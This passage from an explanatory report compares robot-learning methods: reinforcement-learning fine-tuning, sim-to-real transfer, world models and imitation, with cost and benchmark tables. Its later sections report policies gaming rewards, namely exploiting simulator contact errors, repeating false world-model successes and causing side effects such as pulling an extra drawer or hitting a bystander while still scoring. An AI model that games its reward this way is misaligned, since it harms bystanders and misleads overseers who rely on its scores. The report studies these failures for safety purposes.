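HIL-SERL failed to learn the same cable task from the same amount of data. Charles Xu worked on both systems, so inexperience with the older one is an unlikely explanation. The researchers attribute the failure to the task's long horizon, because HIL-SERL chose each of several hundred commands separately. Their own method also became unreliable when they made it choose single commands, although that version also lacked the RL token. The result suggests that HIL-SERL depends on keeping the number of decisions small, which is consistent with its earlier successes.

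A follow-up, *eRLT* (2026), makes the token from several of the VLA's layers instead of compressing only the final one. It selects the information most relevant to the robot's actions.

### Getting more from a few attempts

In IG-RFT, by Su and colleagues, robots practise whole tasks with several stages, such as packing a parcel or moving drinks from a crowded container to a narrow shelf. The policy first imitates 60 demonstrations per task, then trains on them again, giving more weight to actions with a high advantage, and finally practises for 40 attempts while a person watches and corrects it.

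The method changes how much the robot explores during an attempt. Software masks the robot out of the camera image and measures whether anything else is moving, which indicates that the robot is handling an object. A network learns to predict this measurement. The policy then varies its movements more while the arm is travelling and less while it is touching something, because a random movement does little harm in open space but can make the robot lose its grip. The reward also includes credit for finishing each stage of the task, based on stage labels from a vision-language model.

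| Task | Imitation | Advantage-weighted regression on demonstrations | IG-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a parcel | 15% | 35% | 85% |
| Put fruit and vegetables in a bag | 30% | 55% | 95% |
| Stack blocks by colour | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Put drinks on a shelf | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Average | 18.8% | 40.0% | 85.0% |

The comparison methods learned from 100 demonstrations without human corrections, so the rise from 40% to 85% can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. When the team skipped the middle stage and went straight from imitation to supervised practice, success averaged 63.8%. Training on weighted demonstrations first therefore seems to make the corrections more useful.

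The evidence for varying the amount of exploration is weaker. Without this variation, success fell by 15 percentage points on each of the two tasks tested, but with 20 trials per task, that is only three attempts. Removing the rewards for individual stages lowered success by more, an average of 27.5 points.

AutoSERL, another recent system, automates the corrections. It needs one demonstration, and uses the recorded path to guide the robot when the robot strays or gets stuck. If the robot reaches a failure state, it returns to a recovery point on that path. The guidance switches off once the policy can complete the task alone. On six tasks involving insertion, hanging and hinges, AutoSERL matched HIL-SERL, and it succeeded every time at insertion. A single recorded path is a sensible guide when a plug always goes into the same socket, but it would be much less useful for a crumpled shirt,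 which needs different movements each time.

### What the practice costs

The methods need very different amounts of human work and robot time. RECAP's robot hours below are upper estimates because they assume every practice attempt lasted until the time limit.

| Method | Part the robot practises | Demonstrations for each task | Practice for each task | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
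| HIL-SERL | 2 to 14 seconds | 20 to 30 | 1 to 2.5 hours in most cases | Watching, correcting and some resetting |
| RL tokens | 5 to 20 seconds | 1 to 10 hours | 400 to 1,000 attempts, with 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data | Handing over control, judging, resetting and some correcting |
| IG-RFT | A whole task with several stages | 60 | 40 attempts | Watching and correcting |
| RECAP | A whole task of up to 10 minutes | Varies by task | 600 to 1,920 attempts, or up to 33 to 320 robot hours | Judging and resetting every attempt, and correcting some |

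The short training times can be misleading. HIL-SERL's 1 to 2.5 hours include pauses and computing, but a person has to be present throughout, and each new task has to be learned from scratch. For the network cable, the RL token method needed only 15 minutes of robot data, but the session took two hours because of resets and other overhead. RL tokens and RECAP also depend on a VLA already trained on a very large collection of demonstrations.

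RECAP needs more human work as the robot makes more attempts. An operator corrected the espresso robot in about half of its practice episodes. Amin and colleagues suggest that future systems could automate some of this work, for example by having a high-level policy plan how to reset the scene.

Robot time is also a limit. If each task took 320 hours, the upper estimate for box assembly, teaching 100 tasks would take 32,000 robot hours. A single robot would need more than three and a half years of nonstop practice, and a fleet of 50 would need almost four weeks.

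## Can the practice be moved into simulation?

A simulator can produce hours of robot practice much faster than a fleet of real robots can. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm by running 1,024 simulated copies of it at once. With that many copies, 320 hours of practice, the upper estimate for box assembly, would take about 19 minutes even if each copy moved no faster than a real arm.

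This speed matters because learning from scratch takes many attempts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take a physical robot months. Simulated robots also don't wear out, and software can reset a scene instantly. The reward can be exact too, because the simulator stores the position of every object.

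### Where simulation and reality differ

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it as a difference in expected return:

$$G(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from physics. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid, simplify their shapes and check for contact only at fixed intervals. Many simulated cameras also leave out lens flare and other distortions. Simulated motors typically respond at once, whereas real ones lag, and messages between a real robot's computers can arrive late or get lost.

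Differences of a few millimetres between simulation and reality can matter. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested a simulation-trained policy for picking up objects after raising the table by 6 mm. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper and the same policy, it lifted the object in 63.3% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

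The overview *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending the same commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing their movements to find errors in the simulated physics. Marangola and colleagues did this with back-and-forth joint movements, then adjusted the simulated friction and motor settings until the two arms moved alike. *Physical AI* also includes faulty success checks in the gap between simulation and reality. For example, a simulator might count a plug as inserted before a real one would latch.

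### Randomising the simulator

Engineers can't measure everything, so they also vary what they are unsure of. In domain randomisation, they change the simulator's friction, lighting and other properties from one episode to the next. A policy that works across all these versions is more likely to work on the real robot, which is in effect one more version.

The best-known early example is a five-fingered hand from OpenAI. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained it entirely in simulation. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, and the policy learned to turn them. Training began with a single simulated environment, and an algorithm widened the range of conditions as the policy improved.

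The policy had a memory, which it used to adapt to the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again.

The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand, using a sequence of 43 turns and flips that is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. The best policy, trained for months, completed at least half the sequence six times and all of it twice. Finishing the full sequence in two of ten trials would mean about 96% reliability per move if the moves were independent. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomisation completed an average of 1.8 moves.

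These results depended on sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. When the researchers used cameras for this instead, the best policy completed half the sequence twice and never finished it.

Randomisation slows learning, because the robot has to handle a wider range of conditions. It also can't make up for physical effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, if a simulated cable can't twist, varying its friction won't teach the robot about twisting.

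### A teacher that sees everything

OpenAI's policy received the cube's position as numbers, which a separate network estimated from camera images. Describing a crumpled shirt this way would be much harder. Teacher-student training instead produces a policy that acts on images directly.

Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives the exact state of the simulated world. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher using only camera images and measurements of the robot's own position. For part of this training, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

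Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, used this method to train a humanoid to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. The teacher earned rewards for each stage and started its practice episodes at points from 200 demonstrations, which people had recorded by controlling the simulated robot. Its success rate reached nearly 95% with these starting points but stayed below 10% without them. Training the student took 64 graphics processors.

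The real robot then completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (92%) without any real-world practice, at 20.2 seconds per cycle. A human operator with more than 1,000 hours of experience never failed but took 21.4 seconds per cycle, while a near-beginner succeeded 73% of the time. Because each cycle is short, the result is better evidence that the robot can repeat a task reliably than that it can learn a task lasting minutes.

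A student can't always copy its teacher, because the teacher may act on information that the images don't contain. For instance, a teacher that receives the exact position of a hidden hole can move straight to it. The student may first need to move its camera to find the hole, which the teacher never demonstrates.

Marangola and colleagues avoided this problem by training the image-based policy directly with reinforcement learning. Only the value function received the exact state, and the robot doesn't need it after training. To reduce computation, they used an image network already trained on ordinary photographs and left it unchanged. They gave both approaches the same amount of computation.

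| Task | Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Direct | 99.7% | 100% |
| | Teacher-student | 96.4% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | Direct | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| | Teacher-student | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg | Direct | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| | Teacher-student | 78.5% | 23.3% |

The real results come from 20 trials for the cube and 30 for each of the other tasks. For each method, the table gives the training run that did best on the real arm, so the figures somewhat overstate how well both perform. Still, the two methods differed by 4 percentage points at inserting pegs in simulation and by 43 points in reality. Changing the image network had an even larger effect. With one alternative, success at the same task fell from 82% to 73% in simulation and from 67% to 3% in reality.

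The two approaches can also be combined. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid that learns to open doors. The student first imitates its teacher, then practises in simulation, where it is rewarded only for success. In this second stage the student learns from images with a sparse reward, but the teacher has already done most of the exploration.

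### Rebuilding a real scene

Randomisation prepares a robot for many possible scenes. In real-to-sim-to-real transfer, engineers instead copy one scene into a simulator, let the robot practise there, and put the resulting policy on the real robot. They often reproduce the scene's appearance with Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new angles. Software called a physics engine calculates movement and contact. Photographs reveal little about weight or friction, so engineers measure or estimate those separately.

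Results on real robots vary. In *π_RL* (2025), a policy trained by imitation failed at a real task but succeeded 40% of the time after reinforcement learning in a reconstructed scene. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) matched the simulated camera and arm to the real ones and tested the robot on closing a drawer. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts both before and after practice in simulation, although its movements became more direct.

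Adding real practice produced a much higher success rate. In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of five laboratory tasks. They first trained a policy with simulated demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and used the simulator's exact records to train a network that estimates progress from images. The robot then practised in the real laboratory with rewards from this network and help from a person. Average success reached 98%, with at most 25 minutes of real interaction per task. *TwinRL* (2026) similarly uses simulated attempts to guide exploration on the real robot.

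### Practising inside a learned world model

A robot can also practise in a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe. Because the model learns from recordings, nobody has to specify the stiffness of a fabric. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way in *RISE*, which *Embodied Intelligence Upgraded* lists under the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference.

RISE starts from a moment in a real recording. The policy proposes an action chunk, a video model predicts the images that would follow, and a value function scores how close each image is to success. The advantage of the chunk is the average predicted score minus the current one:

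$$A(o_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the chunk, $H$ is its length and $\hat{o}_{t+k}$ is the predicted observation after $k$ steps. If the current score is 0.40 and the predicted images score 0.46 on average, the advantage is +0.06. The policy then learns from the labelled chunks much as it does in RECAP.

Errors build up when a video model predicts from its own predictions, so RISE predicts at most two chunks in a row. The predictions don't have to reach the end of the task because the value function scores partial progress. The value function learned from real failures as well as successes.

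The team tested the policies on a real two-armed robot. The comparison with RECAP used the same starting model and the same recordings.

| Task | Imitation | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks on a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Pack and zip a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

All these figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per task, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain. RISE was still well ahead on all three tasks. The version of RECAP tested here also started from an older model than the one Amin and colleagues used for espresso.

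RISE still needed a lot of real data. In separate tests on brick sorting, it succeeded 50% of the time when real recordings made up 60% of the training data, but only 5% of the time when they made up 10%. It also needed a lot of computing power. The video model's general training took about seven days on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and adapting it to the tasks took about three more days on eight chips. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still predict physically impossible events in rare situations.

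### What simulators could do by late 2026

In November 2026, NVIDIA presented version 3.0 of Isaac Lab, its open-source software for training robots in simulation. Docca, writing for the company, reports that the new version can model cables, cloth and many-jointed hands through closer integration with Newton, an open-source physics engine. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for skilled handling from camera images, training ran up to 2.5 times as fast as with the previous version of Isaac Lab and an older engine, PhysX. This figure does not measure how well the trained policies work on real robots.

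Simulated scenes are also becoming easier to build. According to Docca, AI agents can set up training environments in Isaac Lab 3.0, and MicroAGI has automated how it creates and calibrates the scenes for its cable-swapping robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), again a company's own account, describes a similar service for turning real environments into simulations.

Simulated cloth doesn't always behave realistically. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists errors in how it drapes, stretches and rubs against itself. Wang, Chou and colleagues built a learned simulator that predicts more than 50 frames a second, but they warn in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* that cloth "will look strange" if a user moves the robot's arms beyond what the training data covered.

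### Simulated or real experience?

Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026) argues that robots will develop much as language models did. Those models first learned by imitating text, then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding. Vedder thinks that robots trained by imitation have similar reliability problems, and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He is highly confident that real-to-sim-to-real transfer will solve this, using a traditional simulator instead of a learned world model.

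Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence put more weight on real experience in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task*. According to its published summary, they think simulated data alone can't prepare robots for the complexity of the physical world. Hausman expects working robots to become the largest source of data, and expects that data to have a negative cost because the robots' work is worth money. Physical Intelligence's business depends on this approach, so its researchers have a commercial interest in the answer.

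Vedder's strongest point is that simulation can save human work. With RECAP, people had to judge and reset every practice attempt, while the humanoid that moved objects between tables needed no practice in the real world. The comparison with language models is imperfect, though, because a computer can check the answers to many maths problems exactly, but a simulator relies on approximate physics to determine whether a peg fits.

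The results so far are also weaker than Vedder's confidence suggests. Practice in simulation alone gave 40% success in one reconstructed scene and no improvement in the drawer test, and the 98% in the laboratory was reached with practice on the real robot as well. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, wrote in September that reinforcement learning had yet to deliver strong results in manipulation because tasks are hard to simulate accurately. Paxton overlooks what robots have learned by practising in the real world, including how to make espresso and assemble boxes, but the description fits simulation's record on long tasks.

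The evidence supports Physical Intelligence's claim that real experience matters, but a robot may need much less of it than RECAP used. RISE got better results than RECAP from the same recordings, and the laboratory robots needed no more than 25 minutes of real interaction per task. Data from working robots helps, as the fall in interventions at Weave's laundromat showed, but a company can collect it only once its robots are good enough for customers to use.

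For now, combining simulation with real practice looks better than relying on either alone. Simulation can provide most of the exploration, and real practice can correct what the simulator gets wrong. A fairer comparison of the two approaches would use the same task, lasting several minutes, and give each the same number of human hours, including time spent building the simulator.

### When the physics is wrong

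Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns the most reward, even if that behavior relies on an error in the simulator. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a legged robot that earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering its feet, a movement the physical robot couldn't reproduce. A similar mistake with a strong arm could do damage. For example, if simulated parts never bend or break, the policy may learn to ram them into place.

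Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that PhysX, a widely used simulator, can get contact badly wrong. In one test, a simulated robot correctly placed a can in a basket. PhysX then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and pushed it out within a single 4-millisecond step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, and the attempt counted as a failure.

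On five tasks of placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an error of this kind. So did 19 of its successes, some of which probably counted as successes because the can landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues tested policies that had already finished training, but a robot practising in this simulator would sometimes have received the wrong reward.

Running a policy in a second physics engine can help expose such errors. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions without a robot, PhysX threw it out of 91% of them, while another engine, MuJoCo, did so in 5% on its default settings. The false contacts disappeared with the threshold used in a later version of PhysX. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets users switch between PhysX and Newton, which makes this check easier.

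Learned world models can be wrong in the policy's favour too. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of walking, with no falls among them. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of episodes inside them, but in all 80 test episodes outside them. For tasks with objects, *WoVR* (2026) reports that errors in long predictions can produce false successes, which the policy then learns to repeat. It reduces the problem by starting predictions close to the critical moments of a task. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to predictions that look unreliable.

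Some mistakes matter only on a real robot. If a policy sets a target 6 mm below a table's surface, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre presses down with 60 newtons. Randomising the simulation doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In *Real-DRL* (2025), a controller for a four-legged robot was trained with random delays and forces, but this didn't guarantee the real robot's safety.

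People are especially hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simple figures with preset movements and basic reactions, which a policy could exploit. For example, if the simulated people always step out of the robot's way, the policy may never learn to stop for them.

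## Is reinforcement learning needed, or is imitating people enough?

Trial and error on real robots takes a lot of human time, and simulators get some of the physics wrong. Developers could avoid both problems if robots could learn long tasks just by copying people.

### The case for imitation

The best evidence for imitation is π0.7, the general model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It was trained with an imitation objective and no reward. Ai and colleagues compared it with the specialist models that had practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. π0.7 did about as well as the specialists on all these tasks without extra training for any of them. It also completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialists at folding varied laundry and assembling boxes.

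The model succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with a larger pair of arms, even though the company had no recordings of those arms doing laundry. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

Robots can also learn a new task by imitation from very little data. NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 averages a 71% success rate after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. But MicroAGI still added reinforcement learning in simulation when it adapted GR00T 2 to swap cables.

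### How copying errors compound

The classic objection to imitation is that small mistakes lead to bigger ones. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get.

Suppose an attempt takes $T$ decisions, and a bad decision costs 1 while a good one costs 0. In the situations a demonstrator would reach, the policy chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so every later decision is bad too. A first mistake at decision $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular decision is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most

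$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

The last expression is the standard bound. If a robot makes an espresso in 200 one-second decisions with an error rate of 0.1%, the sum is about 20 bad decisions. Doubling the task's length raises it to about 80.

If an attempt is scored only on whether it finally succeeds, the harm from mistakes grows more slowly with task length. The chance of making any mistake is at most $\epsilon T$, which is 20% in this example. To guarantee that mistakes spoil no more than 1% of attempts, the policy could make at most one mistake per 20,000 decisions.

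Real robots usually do better than the worst case, because many mistakes are harmless and demonstrations can include recoveries. Predicting actions in chunks also helps by reducing $T$, provided the policy can still predict each chunk accurately.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches, and the policy trains on those answers as well. If each mistake leads to at most $u$ extra bad decisions before the robot recovers, counting the mistake itself, the total is roughly $u\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, that is one bad decision per espresso instead of 20.

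DAgger uses no reward, so it is still imitation. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to let a robot practise, but it doesn't show that the robot needs reinforcement learning.

### What a reward adds

The HIL-SERL experiments are more direct evidence for reinforcement learning, because the imitation policies in most of those tests also learned from human corrections. On average, the imitation policies still succeeded only about half as often as the policies that learned from rewards as well.

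Training with a reward can also make a robot faster than the people it learned from. After practice, Physical Intelligence's robot plugged in a network cable in less than half the time a person needed to do it by steering the same robot. A policy trained to copy people can learn to favour their fastest attempts, but it has no direct way to discover a faster method that nobody recorded.

Reliability matters as much as speed. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time will fail ten times in a shift of 200 attempts, and someone has to deal with each failure. That may be acceptable in a laundromat with remote staff on call, but less so in a home where nobody is watching. RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on two of its hardest tasks, with some help from human corrections.

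### What π0.7 copied

π0.7 is weaker evidence for pure imitation than its training formula suggests. Its data include human demonstrations, videos of people and episodes that earlier models recorded while running robots on their own. Ai and colleagues state that some of these episodes came from π\*0.6 "during RL training". π\*0.6 is the model that practised espresso, laundry and boxes with RECAP, so π0.7 did copy policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers call this a kind of distillation, in which one model takes on the skills of others by imitating them.

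To test how much such data mattered, the team trained a version of π0.7 without any episodes from autonomous evaluations. It did significantly worse on all the tasks from the π\*0.6 study, especially in successful attempts per hour. But this also removed episodes from policies trained without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing each kind. A cleaner test would remove only the episodes from policies trained with reinforcement learning and replace them with the same number of other episodes.

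The model also learned from judgments about how well each attempt went. Its training episodes carry labels for their length, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a segment. When the robot works, the team asks the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a length shorter than about 85% of the recorded episodes for that task. Without these labels, π0.7 again did significantly worse.

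In a separate test on T-shirts and shorts, the researchers gradually added slower and sloppier human demonstrations to the training data. The policy kept improving as the data grew when it was trained with the labels, but it could get worse without them.

π0.7's labels for quality and mistakes are similar to RECAP's advantage labels, except that people supply them, whereas RECAP's come from a value function. Both policies learn from information about success that plain imitation ignores.

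π0.7 therefore shows that one model can match several specialists without practising their tasks itself. It doesn't show that human demonstrations alone would have been enough. The model also matched specialists at peeling vegetables and turning a shirt inside out, but those specialists had learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison says little about what practice would add.

Success rates often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks but were 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as one way to close that gap.

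Imitation is enough to make a robot useful at many long tasks. Reinforcement learning is most valuable when people's demonstrations are too slow or unreliable. Some robots may not need to practise, since they can copy what other robots learn.

### Results on independent tests

The results for π0.7 and GR00T 2 come from the companies that built them. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test maintained by a non-profit foundation, with no commercial funding. They trained 30 robot models on a shared set of demonstrations, 100 for each training task, and tested them on 42 simulated tasks. They also tested ten models on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task and three scorers who didn't know which model they were watching. The results below date from July 2026.

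| Test | Best model | Success | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of five categories | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Long tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Precise tasks | X-VLA | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Tasks absent from the training data | π0.5 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Real robots | π0.5 | 12.8% | 100% |

On the real robots, π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten trials but never inserted a charger. On the simulated long tasks, the best model scored 25.7 out of 100 for partial progress but finished only 14.9% of its attempts. Chen and colleagues write that small errors can build up until later stages fail, which is consistent with the concern about compounding errors.

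Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, lowered scores even more. When the researchers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects, the score of the best simulated model fell from 22.0 to 1.6. The highest score any model achieved under these changes was only 7.0.

These results show that 100 demonstrations per task achieve little on hard tasks, even with a pre-trained model. They don't show that reinforcement learning would do better, because the benchmark provides demonstrations but no practice. The July ranking leaves out π0.7 and GR00T 2, but includes an earlier NVIDIA model, GR00T N1.7, which succeeded in 1.7% of real trials. If GR00T 2 needs only five demonstrations to reach 95% success, it must be far better than its predecessor, or NVIDIA's tasks must be much easier.

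### General AI models as robot controllers

The RoboDojo ranking has changed quickly since July. The Chinese company 原力灵机 took first place in August, according to 雷峰网's *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*. GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model OpenAI released in September, then led briefly. Astra specifies the gripper's positions itself, whereas earlier language models mostly gave instructions to a separate robot model (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

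*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports an index that combines several robot benchmarks. By late November, two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best model could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, succeeding in at least 80% of attempts. Three months later, the best model could do 43% of them reliably.

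The hardest real tasks are still mostly unsolved. On the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the leading general model completes one in ten of them, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. These figures seem to include failed attempts, in which case a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $11.50.

Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The first projection is based on only three months of progress.

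Direct control seems to work better than choosing from ready-made movements. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a hard object-selection test when it steered the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional software. It succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test when it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements.

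Astra's main weakness is speed. Williams reports that it pauses for seconds before each movement, while π0.7 starts a new action chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A robot that waits several seconds can still stack blocks, but it can't catch a slipping cup. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot.

One solution is to combine the two kinds of model. Astra and π0.5 together reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo's gripper tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). Anthropic has tested general models with several kinds of control, from setting motor torques directly to giving high-level instructions to a pretrained robot policy. It reports that the models are getting better at robotics.

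General models can also improve by trial and error without any change to their networks, by rewriting their own instructions. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid. It then faces ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

The success of general models doesn't settle whether imitation is enough, because developers train them with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Playground believes that AI companies are now also fine-tuning these models for robots, since the newest ones control robots much better than their coding skill would predict. Public results can't confirm this or show which training method produced the improvement.

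### Which safety concerns depend on the training method

Some dangers come from optimising a reward, while others would exist in any robot whose controller is a neural network.

| Concern | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a gap in the reward or a faulty success check | Mainly reinforcement learning |
| Exploiting errors in a simulator | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Trying risky movements during practice | Mainly reinforcement learning on real robots |
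| Copying people's unsafe habits | Imitation, including systems that add practice later |
| Acting wrongly in unfamiliar situations | Any learned controller |
| Failing to see a person or reacting too late | Any learned controller |
| Pressing too hard because of a wrong target position | Any learned controller |

The first three concerns are weaker for imitation because it doesn't search for actions that score well. A team that gives more weight to high-scoring recordings can still reward the wrong behaviour, although the policy can only favour actions already in the recordings. With DAgger, an unfinished policy controls a real robot, so people nearby need protection even though no reward is involved.

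Robots trained by imitation can also make unfamiliar movements. When π0.7 folded shirts on the larger arms, it gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper. This grip suited the larger arms, but nobody had demonstrated it for laundry on them. An engineer who checked only the original laundry demonstrations would not have seen the movement.

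Methods other than reinforcement learning can also push a robot to work fast. RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step, while π0.7's operators ask it for a short episode. Either method could favour quick movements that leave less time to stop for a person.

Distillation makes the division between reinforcement learning and imitation even less clear. A specialist policy might learn to bump the coffee grinder because its reward doesn't penalise the impact. If people rate its quick, successful episodes highly, a general model trained on them may copy the bump without optimising a reward itself. To check whether a robot could have copied such a fault, a buyer would need to know which policies produced its training data, as well as how the final model was trained.

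## What goes wrong when the reward leaves out safety?

The espresso robot loses no reward for hitting the grinder as long as it serves the coffee in time. Its reward is incomplete because it leaves out something people care about. An incomplete reward might also have no penalty for a spill behind the machine or an arm that swings close to someone's face, so the robot can complete the task and still cause harm. A gameable reward gives high scores even when the robot fails at the task. For example, a robot might earn full marks for holding a cup in front of a shelf because the camera can't show the gap between them.

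Both faults matter more during training than when a team sorts recordings. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 methods of judging robots, from human raters to formal proofs. It points out that occasional errors average out when a team uses scores to choose among existing recordings. But a robot that trains on the scores learns to do whatever scores well, so even a rare type of wrongly scored attempt can spoil the result.

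### A careful method and a hasty one

Suppose the espresso robot can work in two ways. The careful method takes 9,000 steps (three minutes) and fails 1% of the time. The hasty one takes 7,500 steps (two and a half minutes) and fails 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one. With a reward of −1 per step and −$C$ for failure, the expected returns are

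$$J_{\text{careful}} = -9{,}000 - 0.01\,C, \qquad J_{\text{hasty}} = -7{,}500 - 0.05\,C$$

The hasty method wins whenever $0.04\,C$ is less than 1,500, which means whenever $C$ is below 37,500.

| Penalty for failure, $C$ | Careful | Hasty | Better return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −9,100 | −8,000 | Hasty |
| 37,500 | −9,375 | −9,375 | Equal |
| 100,000 | −10,000 | −12,500 | Careful |

Engineers choose $C$, and Amin and colleagues describe theirs only as a constant large enough to give failed episodes low values. At 50 steps a second, 37,500 steps take 12.5 minutes, so setting $C$ below 37,500 means treating a failure as less serious than a 12.5-minute delay. That may be reasonable for a wasted coffee but not for a broken machine, and the same $C$ applies to both.

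A larger penalty doesn't prevent harm that the success label doesn't record. Another method might take 7,500 steps and fail only 1% of the time, but in one attempt out of 100 hit a bystander's arm and still serve the coffee. Its return would be $-7{,}500 - 0.01\,C$, which is 1,500 points higher than the careful method's, whatever the value of $C$.

### What success labels leave out

The espresso robot's success label counts spills and a dropped portafilter as failures, but in the towel-folding test by Mao and colleagues, a robot could meet every condition for success even after knocking a glass off the table.

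Side effects are changes to the surroundings that the task doesn't require. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, measured one in simulation. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The policy had first learned by imitation, and the researchers then trained it further using the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer was open.

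The success rate rose by 13.9 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer at least 2 cm further out also rose, by 5 points (95% interval about 1 to 10). Roughly two thirds of that increase came from attempts that counted as successes, because the reward correctly scored the middle drawer but did not include the upper one. An extra open drawer does little harm, but a reward that scores only the target object would also carry no penalty for spilling a pan of hot oil.

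Higher success rates therefore don't imply greater safety. Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

### When failures score well

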